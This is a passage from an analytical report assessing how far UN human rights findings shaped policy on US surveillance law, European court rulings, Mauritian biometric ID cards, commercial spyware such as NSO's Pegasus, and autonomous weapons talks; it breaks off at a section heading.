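| October 2022 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14086, which requires intelligence collection to be necessary and proportionate |
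| 2023 | The Committee reviews the United States again |
| April 2024 | Congress renews Section 702, the main law for collecting foreigners' communications from US companies |

PPD-28 came before both the Committee's observations and OHCHR's report, so neither can have caused it. The resolution preceded it by only a month. By then, allied governments had been protesting for half a year, and a review panel Obama appointed had already given him its recommendations. The resolution may have added a little to the embarrassment, but the evidence supports only a grade of "timing only".

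Executive Order 14086 uses almost the same words as the UN standard, but pressure from Europe explains the order better than UN influence does. In July 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the arrangement under which many companies sent personal data from Europe to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Biden's order was part of the deal to restore those transfers. "Necessary" and "proportionate" are standard terms of European law, and the court could interrupt a valuable flow of data if Washington did nothing. The Committee had no comparable leverage, and here too only the timing suggests that it had any influence.

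### Section 702 and the case for disregard

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best place to look for a direct effect, because it allows what the Committee objected to. It lets US agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. Instead, a special court approves procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then directs American communications companies to assist. The programme has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

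The United States plainly disregarded the Committee's criticism about the treatment of foreigners, which it had heard twice. When Congress renewed the law in April 2024, within months of the Committee's second review, it did not add the protection for foreigners that the Committee wanted. It expanded the government's power by widening the range of companies that the government could direct to help and by allowing officials to search the collected data when vetting foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States. Congress also tightened some rules on FBI searches, mostly for the benefit of Americans.

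Two years later, on 12 June 2026, Section 702 lapsed anyway. The House had passed a renewal to 2029 by 235 votes to 191 in April, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). Collection continues because the special court reportedly approved another year of it in March and existing orders remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The orders last until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

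Supporters and opponents in Congress argued about what should happen when an American's messages turn up in the data, particularly whether an agent should need a warrant to search for them. Very little of the debate concerned the rights of foreigners. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a similar argument in the American courts, where a federal appeals court in 2019 and a district judge in 2024 gave some support to a warrant requirement, while the special surveillance court rejected it. These disputes rest on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Personal politics also mattered. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose a loyalist mortgage official to lead the intelligence community for a short time.

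Clayton and other officials had asked Congress to restore the law, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. This was still undecided as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the current approval ends, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would give foreigners who use American services much more protection than any UN body has won for them. The UN could not fairly claim credit, because the change would come from legislators failing to agree on how to protect Americans. The protection might not last, since two senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

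### UN texts in the European court

The European Court of Human Rights is one of the courts that can give legal force to a UN interpretation of the right to privacy, because its judgments bind the states in its system. But OHCHR's 2014 report relied heavily on the European court's own judgments, including *Weber and Saravia v. Germany*, in which the court listed the minimum safeguards for a surveillance law. When a later European judgment agrees with OHCHR, the court may therefore be following its own precedents rather than the UN.

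In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* that Britain's bulk interception regime violated the right to privacy, partly because no body independent of the government authorised the interception. Campaigners and journalists had challenged the regime, which Snowden had exposed. In 2014, OHCHR had cited the British law as an example of weaker protection for external communications. The judges included resolution 68/167 in their survey of international law but based their reasoning on the European Convention and the court's earlier case law.

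The court was also more permissive than OHCHR. It accepted that states may use bulk interception for national security if they have adequate safeguards at every stage, and it treated the initial copying of messages as a fairly minor intrusion compared with what analysts might do later. Britain had replaced the law in 2016, well before the judgment, and had kept bulk interception. At most, UN texts plausibly made a small contribution here.

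UN human rights bodies can claim more influence in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a February 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the means to decrypt certain users' messages. A Telegram user complained that this was impossible for end-to-end encrypted messages without weakening the protection for everyone. The court agreed that the requirement was disproportionate. The judgment documents UN influence on the court's reasoning, because its discussion of the dangers of weakening encryption refers back to expert material that included OHCHR's 2022 report on privacy.

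The ruling has had no documented influence on Russia, and Telegram users there did not benefit from it directly. The Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, had already expelled Russia in March 2022, and Russia had stopped complying with the court's judgments. The ruling may still matter in other European countries whose governments want access to encrypted messages, because their courts will have to consider it.

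### Fingerprints on Mauritian identity cards

Mauritius is a smaller case, but the link between a UN finding and the government's response is easier to trace. In 2013 the country began to require fingerprints for its national identity card. Under the National Identity Card Act, every applicant had to let officials take and record their fingerprints, unless a disability made that impossible. People who refused to comply faced a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, or roughly $2,300. The government said the purpose was to prevent identity theft.

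Maharajah Madhewoo, a Mauritian citizen, challenged Mauritius's ID card scheme in the national courts, with partial success. The Supreme Court ended the central fingerprint database but left the fingerprints on the cards (Weatherby, 2021, *UN Human Rights Committee holds that the Mauritius ID Card Scheme*). The government changed its rules and destroyed the stored data in 2015. This was probably the biggest gain for privacy in the dispute, and it happened before the UN had decided anything.

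Madhewoo then took the remaining issue to the Human Rights Committee, which adopted its decision in March 2021 and published it that July. The Committee found that keeping his fingerprints on a card would arbitrarily interfere with his privacy, because Mauritius had not shown that it could protect them properly. It asked the state to provide sufficient guarantees, review its grounds for keeping fingerprints on cards, and report back within 180 days, according to Power Law Africa's *Human Rights Committee finds Mauritian biometric identity scheme violates right to privacy* (2021).

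The finding was narrower than a ban on biometric cards. Two members dissented (UN Human Rights Committee, *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)*, 2021). One thought the Committee should have invited submissions from outside experts on such a complex subject. Lalit, a Mauritian political group that opposed the cards, quoted the dissent with approval and called the findings "somewhat threadbare". Lalit had a point, since many countries have biometric identity schemes and a fuller decision would have been more useful to their courts. A decision about inadequate security also makes it easy for a government to respond by promising better security while keeping the fingerprints.

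That is roughly what Mauritius did. The prime minister, Pravind Jugnauth, addressed the Committee's decision when he set out plans for a new card, according to Le Matinal. The separate reason he gave for replacing the old system was that its hardware and software were nearing the end of their working life. At the launch of the new card, he said Mauritius had committed to independent security audits. Biometric Update's *Thales-led consortium wins Mauritius' digital ID card and wallet contract* reports that the government made that commitment to the UN after the 2021 decision.

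The promise of audits therefore counts as documented influence, but it does not show that they were carried out. In 2025, Chan-Meetoo and Chiumbu's *Smart and Mobile ID in Mauritius* still recommended external audits as a way for the country to keep its word to the Committee. The paper also raises concerns about a section of the data protection law that lets the prime minister exempt data from the privacy rules on national security grounds. The new card, introduced in February 2024, counts as "timing only" because the old equipment needed replacing anyway.

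In January 2025, the responsible minister in the next government said that a planned mobile version of the card would use no selfie photographs and would be "based on the physical identity card without any biometric data". This leaves unclear whether fingerprints will stay on the physical card. Six months earlier, Chan-Meetoo and Chiumbu had published a policy brief calling for limits on biometric data. They describe Mauritian authorities as generally responsive to public campaigns. The Committee's decision gave such campaigners something to cite, so it is at best a plausible contributor to the minister's assurance.

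## Did the call for a moratorium on spyware change the trade?

The spyware trade continues seven years after a UN expert called on states to halt it. NSO Group, the Israeli firm at the centre of the dispute, adopted a human rights policy based on the UN's standard for companies, but researchers kept finding its software on the phones of journalists and activists. The United States and the European Union have restricted parts of the trade, though mostly for reasons other than the UN's findings.

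Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell to governments for breaking into people's phones and computers. Because encryption protects messages in transit, an agency may try to read them on the sender's or recipient's phone instead. Pegasus, NSO's main product, can infect a phone through a "zero-click" attack, without the owner opening a link or touching anything. The attacker can then read notes and encrypted messages, look at pictures, and switch on the microphone and camera, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. Most buyers are police forces and intelligence agencies, whose use of spyware has to meet the same privacy standard as any other surveillance.

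### What Kaye asked for

David Kaye, an American law professor, was the special rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020. He argued for the moratorium in a 2019 report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Surveillance and human rights*, after receiving 11 submissions from states and 33 from civil society groups. One of his examples was an Ethiopian-born American in Maryland who had helped members of the Ethiopian diaspora with their computers. Ethiopian agents had sent an activist a document that infected the American's computer with FinSpy, a product of the German-British company Gamma Group. The program allegedly recorded his family's video calls and emails and sent them to servers in Ethiopia. In Mexico, politicians, UN investigators and people reporting on corruption and the drug trade received text messages with links that installed Pegasus.

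Kaye relied heavily on research by Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, rather than examining the phones himself. Citizen Lab (2019) had sent him a summary of its work in February 2019. He wrote that nearly everything the public knew about the industry came from reporters and forensic researchers. His report added a UN expert's authority and a set of proposals to facts that governments could already read elsewhere, so it is harder to credit him with what governments did later.

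Kaye showed that the existing remedies were failing and concluded that a system for controlling spyware "hardly exists". Prosecutors in Munich had refused to investigate a complaint about sales to Bahrain. A British official body had made recommendations to Gamma on the same subject, but Kaye found no evidence that the company had acted on them. When Amnesty International asked Israel's defence ministry to revoke NSO's export licence, the ministry would not confirm that a licence existed. The main international agreement on such exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had covered "intrusion software" since 2013, but it has no means of enforcement and Israel is not a member.

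He recommended that states immediately stop the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of privately developed surveillance tools until they had safeguards that protected human rights. Export licences could resume on either of two conditions:

- **A technical limit.** There is convincing evidence that the tool can be technically restricted to lawful purposes.
- **A legal limit.** The tool goes only to countries where an independent and impartial court must authorise its use.

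The technical condition is very hard to meet. A seller can block Pegasus from targeting a particular country's phone numbers, but no software can distinguish a drug trafficker's phone from that of a reporter writing about drug traffickers. The legal condition is more practical, though it depends on judges refusing unjustified requests.

Kaye also said that before companies resumed sales, they should write human rights conditions into their contracts, build a "kill switch" into their spyware to stop misuse, publish the main findings of audits, and give victims a way to seek compensation. But he did not name a body to decide when a company or country had met the conditions, so each exporting government, including those that had been approving the sales, would have judged the evidence for itself.

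For the longer term, he suggested copying the system for private security companies, in which states, firms and civil society groups run an association and membership depends on audits. He also wanted the Council to set up a group to follow individual cases of digital surveillance. Both ideas were more modest than the moratorium, and governments later came closer to adopting the first.

### NSO's policy and its practice

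NSO's new owner accepted the UN Guiding Principles before Kaye published anything about a moratorium. Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, backed a buyout of NSO by its founders in early 2019. NGOs wrote to Novalpina on 18 February, and it affirmed the principles in its reply of 1 March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Joint Open Letter to Novalpina Capital, CC* (2019). Novalpina later promised a new governance framework within 90 days to bring NSO into "full alignment" with the principles. Citizen Lab objected in its *Letter to Novalpina Capital Regarding Statement on UN Guiding Principles* that the firm had still not answered specific questions about abuses.

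NSO published its human rights policy in September 2019. The company said it would systematically use UN procedures to identify and then prevent or reduce the risks its technology posed to people's rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO group develops human rights policy* (2019). NSO soon claimed to be the only company in the cyber sector whose policies and practices met the Guiding Principles (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Response from NSO Group to Access Now letter*). Access Now, a digital rights group, replied that Nokia and Ericsson had much stronger policies.

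The policy counts as documented influence of the 2011 Guiding Principles because NSO named them as its standard. NSO took them up under pressure from NGOs during a change of ownership, and the commitment came too early to have originated in Kaye's report. NSO also did not follow the report's call to stop selling until it had shown that its safeguards worked.

Kaye wrote to the company in October 2019 to test its claims, asking how the policy would operate, and the UN published the letter. NSO replied. When Amnesty later asked about the alleged misuse of Pegasus by Morocco, NSO said it could not identify its customers and cited its letters to Kaye as a "fulsome description" of its due diligence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group responds to Amnesty International*.

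In its first transparency report, published in June 2021, NSO claimed to have 60 customers in 40 countries. It said that since 2016 it had cut off five customers after investigating misuse and turned down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds. If those figures are right, the company sometimes gave up money because of how a customer behaved or might behave. But it named none of the customers, so outsiders could not check the figures, and the count starts three years before the policy.

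The Pegasus Project began publishing less than three weeks later. More than 80 journalists from 16 media organisations had worked from a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets, according to ARTICLE 19's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts* (2021). A number on the list did not prove that anyone had attacked the phone, so Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones. They found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37, some dating from that same month.

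WhatsApp's lawsuit produced even stronger evidence against the claim that NSO reformed. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in October 2019 for using its service to attack about 1,400 people. Court documents unsealed in 2024 include WhatsApp's account of how NSO operated, based largely on testimony from NSO's own staff. According to this account, NSO kept offering customers a way to infect phones through WhatsApp until some time after May 2020, even though WhatsApp had sued and NSO's human rights policy was already in place. The customer entered a phone number and NSO's system handled every other step. If the account is accurate, NSO was contributing to the harm under the Guiding Principles and had a responsibility to help remedy it.

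Pegasus infections continued under NSO's later owners. Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, sat on the committee that the Parliament set up in 2022 to investigate Pegasus and similar spyware. Feroz's *Das Geschäft mit dem Ausspähen* reports, citing Citizen Lab's findings, that someone infected his iPhone with Pegasus at least three times while he served on it. NSO may well have refused some customers it would once have accepted, but otherwise the policy changed what the company published much more than what its customers could do.

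### What governments did

After the Pegasus Project, eight UN experts renewed the call for a moratorium in August 2021 (UN News, *Spyware*, 2021). Their wording was a little narrower than Kaye's, covering sale and transfer but not use. They also urged Israel to disclose how it had reviewed NSO's exports (Sankaran, *UN experts call for moratorium on sales of ‘life threatening’ spyware technology*, 2021). In 2022 OHCHR also recommended a moratorium on the sale and use of hacking tools until states had adequate safeguards.

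Governments took several steps in these years, and official texts and dates give some idea of how much the UN influenced those steps.

| Measure | What it does | Connection with UN findings |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use regulation, May 2021 | Lets authorities require a licence for exports of surveillance tools that may serve repression | The European Commission proposed the reform in 2016; timing only |
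| US Entity List decision, November 2021 | Makes it very hard for American firms to supply NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru | The rule cites no UN finding; timing only |
| Costa Rica's support for a moratorium, April 2022 | Commits one government to the demand | The UN experts and campaigners had made the same demand; plausible contribution |
| US Executive Order 14093, March 2023 | Stops federal agencies from using spyware that poses certain risks | Relies on the State Department's human rights reports; timing only |
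| Pall Mall Process, 2024, and its code of practice, 2025 | Sets voluntary standards for states | Invokes general UN standards but not the moratorium; plausible contribution |

Costa Rica was the first state to support a moratorium, which allowed campaigners to cite a government's support. But it is not a significant exporter of spyware, so its decision removed little or no spyware from the market.

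The EU regulation applies to the countries where several spyware firms have set up business. If a national authority tells an exporter that a surveillance tool may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, the exporter needs a licence even if the tool is not on a control list. An exporter that discovers such a risk must tell the authority. Kaye had supported stronger European rules, but the reform was already under way when he commented, and at least nine member states were trying to weaken it. The final text lets each member state decide on its own licences, and it does not cover what European police forces buy.

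The US Entity List hurt NSO more than anything the UN did. NSO's listing means that suppliers need a licence to provide it with any item covered by American export controls, and officials refuse these licences by default. The listing does not ban Pegasus or forbid anyone to buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) bases the decision on "investigative information" that NSO and Candiru supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers, among others. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), presents the decision as part of an effort to put human rights at the centre of US foreign policy. Neither document mentions Kaye or any UN body.

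The lack of a citation does not prove that the call had no influence. Such a rule has to rest on specific facts about each company, so a recommendation to halt an entire industry would have been of little use. Officials had Citizen Lab and their own agencies as sources for those facts.

Israel also appears to have tightened its controls. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that the defence ministry had cut the list of countries to which firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The reported cut came three months after the UN experts had put their questions to Israel, but also in the same month as the American decision and after the press had found President Macron's number on the leaked list. The ministry probably gave more weight to a complaint from an ally than to the UN experts' statement.

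Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London in February 2024, and more than 20 states endorsed its code of practice in April 2025. Under the code, governments should put their use of hacking tools under proper legal control and oversight, and consider a vendor's behaviour before buying from it. The code resembles Kaye's suggestion of a voluntary system modelled on the one for private security, involving governments, companies and civil society. Unlike a moratorium, the code allows governments to go on buying such tools.

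### Officials' phones and WhatsApp's lawsuit

Spyware attacks on US officials explain the American measures better than UN advice does. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that users of NSO's technology had targeted US officials as far back as 2014. In December 2021, Reuters reported that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phones of at least nine State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on issues related to it. When President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, his officials said that at least 50 American personnel in ten or more countries were confirmed or suspected targets of commercial spyware.

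The wording of the order fits this explanation, since it deals first with risks to American security and intelligence work, and then with the risk that foreign governments will use the same product against activists, journalists or dissidents. Human rights were a real part of the policy, but Kaye's report had been available for nearly four years by then, and officials emphasised the attacks on Americans.

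WhatsApp's lawsuit did not depend on the UN either. The company had its own records of the attacks, and it worked with Citizen Lab to identify the victims, who included more than 100 human rights activists, according to Amnesty International (2019). In December 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that NSO had broken American and Californian hacking laws and its contract with WhatsApp. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million, nearly all of it punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

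The order probably mattered more than the money. NSO had told the court that the order could put it out of business. But the order protects people only on WhatsApp, and Pegasus can get into phones in other ways.

The leak, the attacks on diplomats and the lawsuit would very likely have happened without Kaye's report. Citizen Lab's work is harder to separate from the UN's, because the lab gave evidence to Kaye, WhatsApp and the press at about the same time. The call for a moratorium gave campaigners an ambitious common demand and may have made narrower measures look moderate by comparison. That would be a real effect, but it would leave few traces in official documents.

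### The trade in late 2026

An American investor group led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, bought NSO in October 2025. A month later the company announced that David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, would become chairman. Friedman has promised to use his ties to the administration to rebuild NSO's American business and recruit US police agencies as customers. The company needs to get off the Entity List to do that, and it was still trying in September 2026, according to Mediafax's *Cel puțin 14 persoane din Serbia, vizate de programe de spionaj*. Panagiotopoulos found that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. It spent at least $190,000 more in 2025. These sums suggest that the listing hurts its business. The committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department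 can keep NSO on the list unless the president overrules it.

American policy has loosened elsewhere. In 2024 the US sanctioned Intellexa, a group of companies that sells a rival product called Predator. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected with the group. An unnamed official told Reuters that each had demonstrated steps to separate themselves from Intellexa (*Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List*, 2025). The Treasury gave no public explanation, and John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab asked when the three had left and what they were doing now, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives*. Tal Dilian, the group's founder, remains under sanctions.

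The US government also buys spyware. The immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon, a spyware firm founded in Israel. Biden's officials suspended the contract to check whether it complied with his executive order, and ICE lifted the suspension in August 2025. The order allowed for this because it restricts only risky products. Austria also wants to put spyware on suspects' phones, Feroz reports, and its constitutional court was due to rule on the plan in autumn 2026.

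Pegasus is still in use. In September 2026 Citizen Lab reported finding traces of it, from December 2025 and January 2026, on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement. According to *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026), this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the group had confirmed forensically. It came a couple of months after the American judge's order, which did not prevent it because the attacker got in through Apple's iMessage. Apple had sent warnings to at least 14 people in Serbia, including an opposition member of parliament. There is no proof that the Serbian government was behind the Pegasus attack, and the speaker of parliament denied that the authorities were spying on students.

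### Why no state stopped the trade

Most of the governments that could impose a moratorium also buy spyware, or want to. Kaye was asking interior ministries and intelligence agencies to give up a tool that many of them valued. A government can restrict exports to foreign dictators without losing much, and it can punish a firm whose software turns up on its diplomats' phones. It would lose more by stopping its own police from buying spyware, which is roughly why the rules cover exports and particular companies while governments keep buying.

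There is also a respectable argument against a moratorium. Some people the police want to watch are planning murders, and encryption can leave investigators with few other ways to read their messages. If the more law-abiding governments stopped selling spyware, buyers could turn to less scrupulous suppliers or write their own. A ban on commercial sales also might not cover programs like NoviSpy, which researchers had linked to the Serbian authorities before they found a new version on another Serbian student's phone.

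The argument is weaker against a temporary halt than against a permanent ban. Police forces managed without Pegasus until fairly recently, and Kaye would have let sales resume to countries where independent judges approved each use. Not every security service can easily replace a zero-click tool, because finding the flaws it depends on takes rare skill and a lot of money. NSO took the idea of a moratorium seriously. Kaye (2023) was still answering the company's objections four years after his report, when the American Bar Association was considering a resolution supporting a moratorium.

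Secrecy protects the trade as well. A parliament cannot easily object to a purchase it does not know about, and a victim who cannot prove which government was responsible has nobody to sue. NSO says it owes its customers confidentiality. WhatsApp overcame this secrecy because it could see the attacks on its own servers and could afford more than five years of litigation, and few victims can do either.

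## What came of the human rights case against autonomous weapons?

In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, asked every state to adopt a moratorium on weapons that choose their own targets. No major military power has done so. Heyns did get governments to discuss these weapons together for the first time, but they soon moved the discussion from the Human Rights Council to a disarmament forum where a single state can block a treaty. In November 2026, the states in that forum agreed to two more years of work, without promising that the result will be binding.

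### Which weapons are autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) takes this definition from the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch.

Suppose a commander launches a small autonomous aircraft over a stretch of road and sets it to attack tanks for the next two hours. She does not know which vehicle it will hit or when, and it will strike without her further approval. If its sensors misidentify a farmer's tractor as a tank, no human gets a chance to notice before the strike. With a remotely piloted drone, a person picks the target and fires, even if that person is far away.

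Weapons that a person supervises and can override fall in between. Heyns thought the power to override might mean little in practice, because the machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot see. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had cited research in which operators performed 50 per cent worse on average when controlling even two unmanned aircraft at once.

The definition is broad enough to include some weapons that are decades old. The United States told the Council in 2013 that its Aegis and Patriot missile defences could already operate autonomously under human supervision. Heyns mentioned a similar naval gun, but wrote that no state had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Taken literally, his moratorium would have covered missile defences like these, which few people wanted to give up. Campaigners have since narrowed the demand. Anews' *Why is the world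 struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

### The case Alston and Heyns made

Alston raised the subject in a 2010 report to the UN General Assembly. He complained that human rights groups treated military robots as science fiction, although South Korea was already testing an armed sentry tower on its northern border that reportedly could fire without a human decision. He wanted the Secretary-General to bring together soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to consider whether robotic weapons should be at least as safe as comparable manned ones, what tests they should pass, and how they should record their actions for investigators. Alston left open whether a machine should ever have full control over lethal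 force. In 2013, Heyns was still asking for an expert group.

Heyns began with the right to life, which prohibits arbitrary killing in war as well as in peace. International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, largely determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Heyns doubted that a machine could tell when a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage seemed harder still, because the value of a target changes during a battle and the law relies on ideas such as good faith and the judgement of a reasonable commander.

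He thought a weapon that only returned fire on a conventional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes might not. He was more worried about police use, because human rights law sets stricter limits on killing outside armed conflict.

Heyns's next argument was about accountability. A robot cannot stand trial, so someone else must answer for an unlawful killing. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it and did nothing, but he may not understand the software well enough to foresee what it will do. Many people build such a weapon, and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. The victim's family could sue the manufacturer, but they would often have to do so in a foreign country, with little money, under laws that courts had hardly tested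 on robots. Heyns argued that if nobody can properly be held responsible, the weapon itself should be unlawful.

He also suggested ways to close the gap, such as assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing recordings of every lethal use. These suggestions weaken the accountability argument for a complete ban, since a state that adopted them could claim to have solved the problem. The recordings might even give investigators better evidence than soldiers usually leave behind.

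In his most ambitious argument, usually called the argument from dignity, Heyns asked whether it would be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He thought a human being should make that decision and bear moral responsibility for it, and he applied this to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

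The difficulty with the dignity argument is that people already kill from a distance without thinking much about each victim. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider every soldier in it. A person decides to shell that trench at that moment, just as a person decides to launch an autonomous aircraft over a road. The moral difference seems to be one of degree. It depends on how much the person knew about the likely victims and how long the weapon searched for targets on its own. Dignity is therefore a better argument for strict limits on area, time and type of target than for a rule that depends on whether a weapon is called "autonomous".

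Heyns asked states to stop testing, producing, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using these weapons until they agreed on an international framework. He wanted the Council to call for national moratoria and the High Commissioner to convene an expert panel that would report within a year. Anyone who wanted to deploy such a weapon would have to show that a specific use was acceptable.

### Might the machines be more careful?

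Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons should be compared with human soldiers, who are often careless and sometimes cruel. Robots do not panic, take revenge or rape. A soldier who is unsure whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, but a robot can move closer and wait until someone fires at it. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from making an unlawful attack. If such machines protected civilians better than human soldiers do, commanders might have a duty to use them.

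Heyns set out this reply at length and accepted much of it. Suppose a campaign by human soldiers would kill 100 civilians and the same campaign by machines would kill 60. Someone who relies on dignity alone has to explain why 40 more people should die so that humans make the decisions. Heyns's better answer was that governments may go to war more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk. If they fought two such campaigns instead of one, 120 civilians would die. Nobody knows whether autonomous weapons would have that effect, and the same worry applies to remotely piloted drones. Alston had argued more simply that the advantages were hypothetical and that the armed forces had rigorously tested few of the robotic systems they were using.

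Several governments also argued that the law already covered these weapons. Britain told the Council that existing law was sufficient and that it would not support a ban. The laws of war do apply to these weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The law is also unclear about how much control a human must keep, which is the main point in dispute.

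### How the issue left the Human Rights Council

Governments debated Heyns's report in Geneva on 30 May 2013. This was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the campaign group Article 36. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) contains transcripts of the speeches. About two dozen states spoke. Pakistan wanted a ban, while Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. Britain was the only state that openly opposed a ban.

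Nobody objected to further discussion, but several governments did not want to hold it in the Council. The United States said the issues went beyond the Council's core expertise. It preferred a forum devoted mainly to the laws of war that included states that had such weapons or were considering them. The European Union also wanted to discuss the matter elsewhere. France named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Brazil suggested the same convention for a future treaty, but thought the Council should keep examining the issue from its own perspective.

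That November, the CCW's parties agreed to hold expert talks, which began in May 2014. In 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts, and in 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. This formally addressed Heyns's concern about accountability, but the principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

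Heyns's influence on the Council debate is documented, since states met to discuss his report and many quoted it. He plausibly also contributed to the convention's mandate, since France proposed the forum in direct response to his report, but he was not working alone. Human Rights Watch had published its own case for a ban in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, a few days before his report appeared online. Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, writes that its members advised Heyns while he was drafting and then lobbied diplomats to support his recommendations. Without his report, the issue would probably still have reached an arms control forum eventually, though perhaps not by the end of 2013.

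There were reasonable arguments for the move. The convention's parties could write binding rules, while the Council's resolutions were not binding. The parties had also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies came to rely on them, and Pakistan cited that ban as a precedent in the 2013 debate. Arms control diplomats also had better access to military engineers and lawyers. But the move gave a veto to the governments most likely to build autonomous weapons.

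### One objection is enough

The CCW's parties decide by consensus. The chair proposes a text, and the parties adopt it if none of them objects. If even one objects, the chair has to change the text or drop it. The convention has 128 parties, so 127 of them could want a treaty and still not get a mandate to negotiate one.

Most objections come long before the final session. Drafters remove whatever they expect a determined state to refuse, and a state can bargain for further cuts by threatening to object. Delaying is also easier than persuading. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a mandate that required it to work by consensus and allowed it ten days of meetings a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The group therefore had 30 days over three years to work on one of the harder problems in arms control.

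The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report described autonomous weapons, included restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law, and affirmed the need for human judgement and control. But Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. It also covered only humanitarian law, rather than all of international law as before.

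The narrower scope cuts out much of the human rights case. Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so rules based only on it would not cover a police force that arms a robot to patrol a border or break up a protest. Heyns expected police to use such weapons and feared it would happen sooner than he had estimated, according to ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*. With ethics left out, the text also has no obvious place for the question of whether a machine should kill an enemy soldier whom the law allows a human to kill. A commitment to consider human rights from the design stage, when changes are cheapest, would also be hard to fit in.

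In addition, about a third of the UN's members have not joined the convention. A state without advanced weapons may see little reason to join, even if other states might one day use such weapons on its territory. At least two dozen states outside the convention attended a General Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

Some of these losses came from keeping the main military powers in the talks. States that wanted tougher rules could have negotiated their own treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties. A consensus text that both countries accept might change more weapons than a strict treaty without them, but only if it requires something they would not have done anyway.

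### What the human rights bodies wrote afterwards

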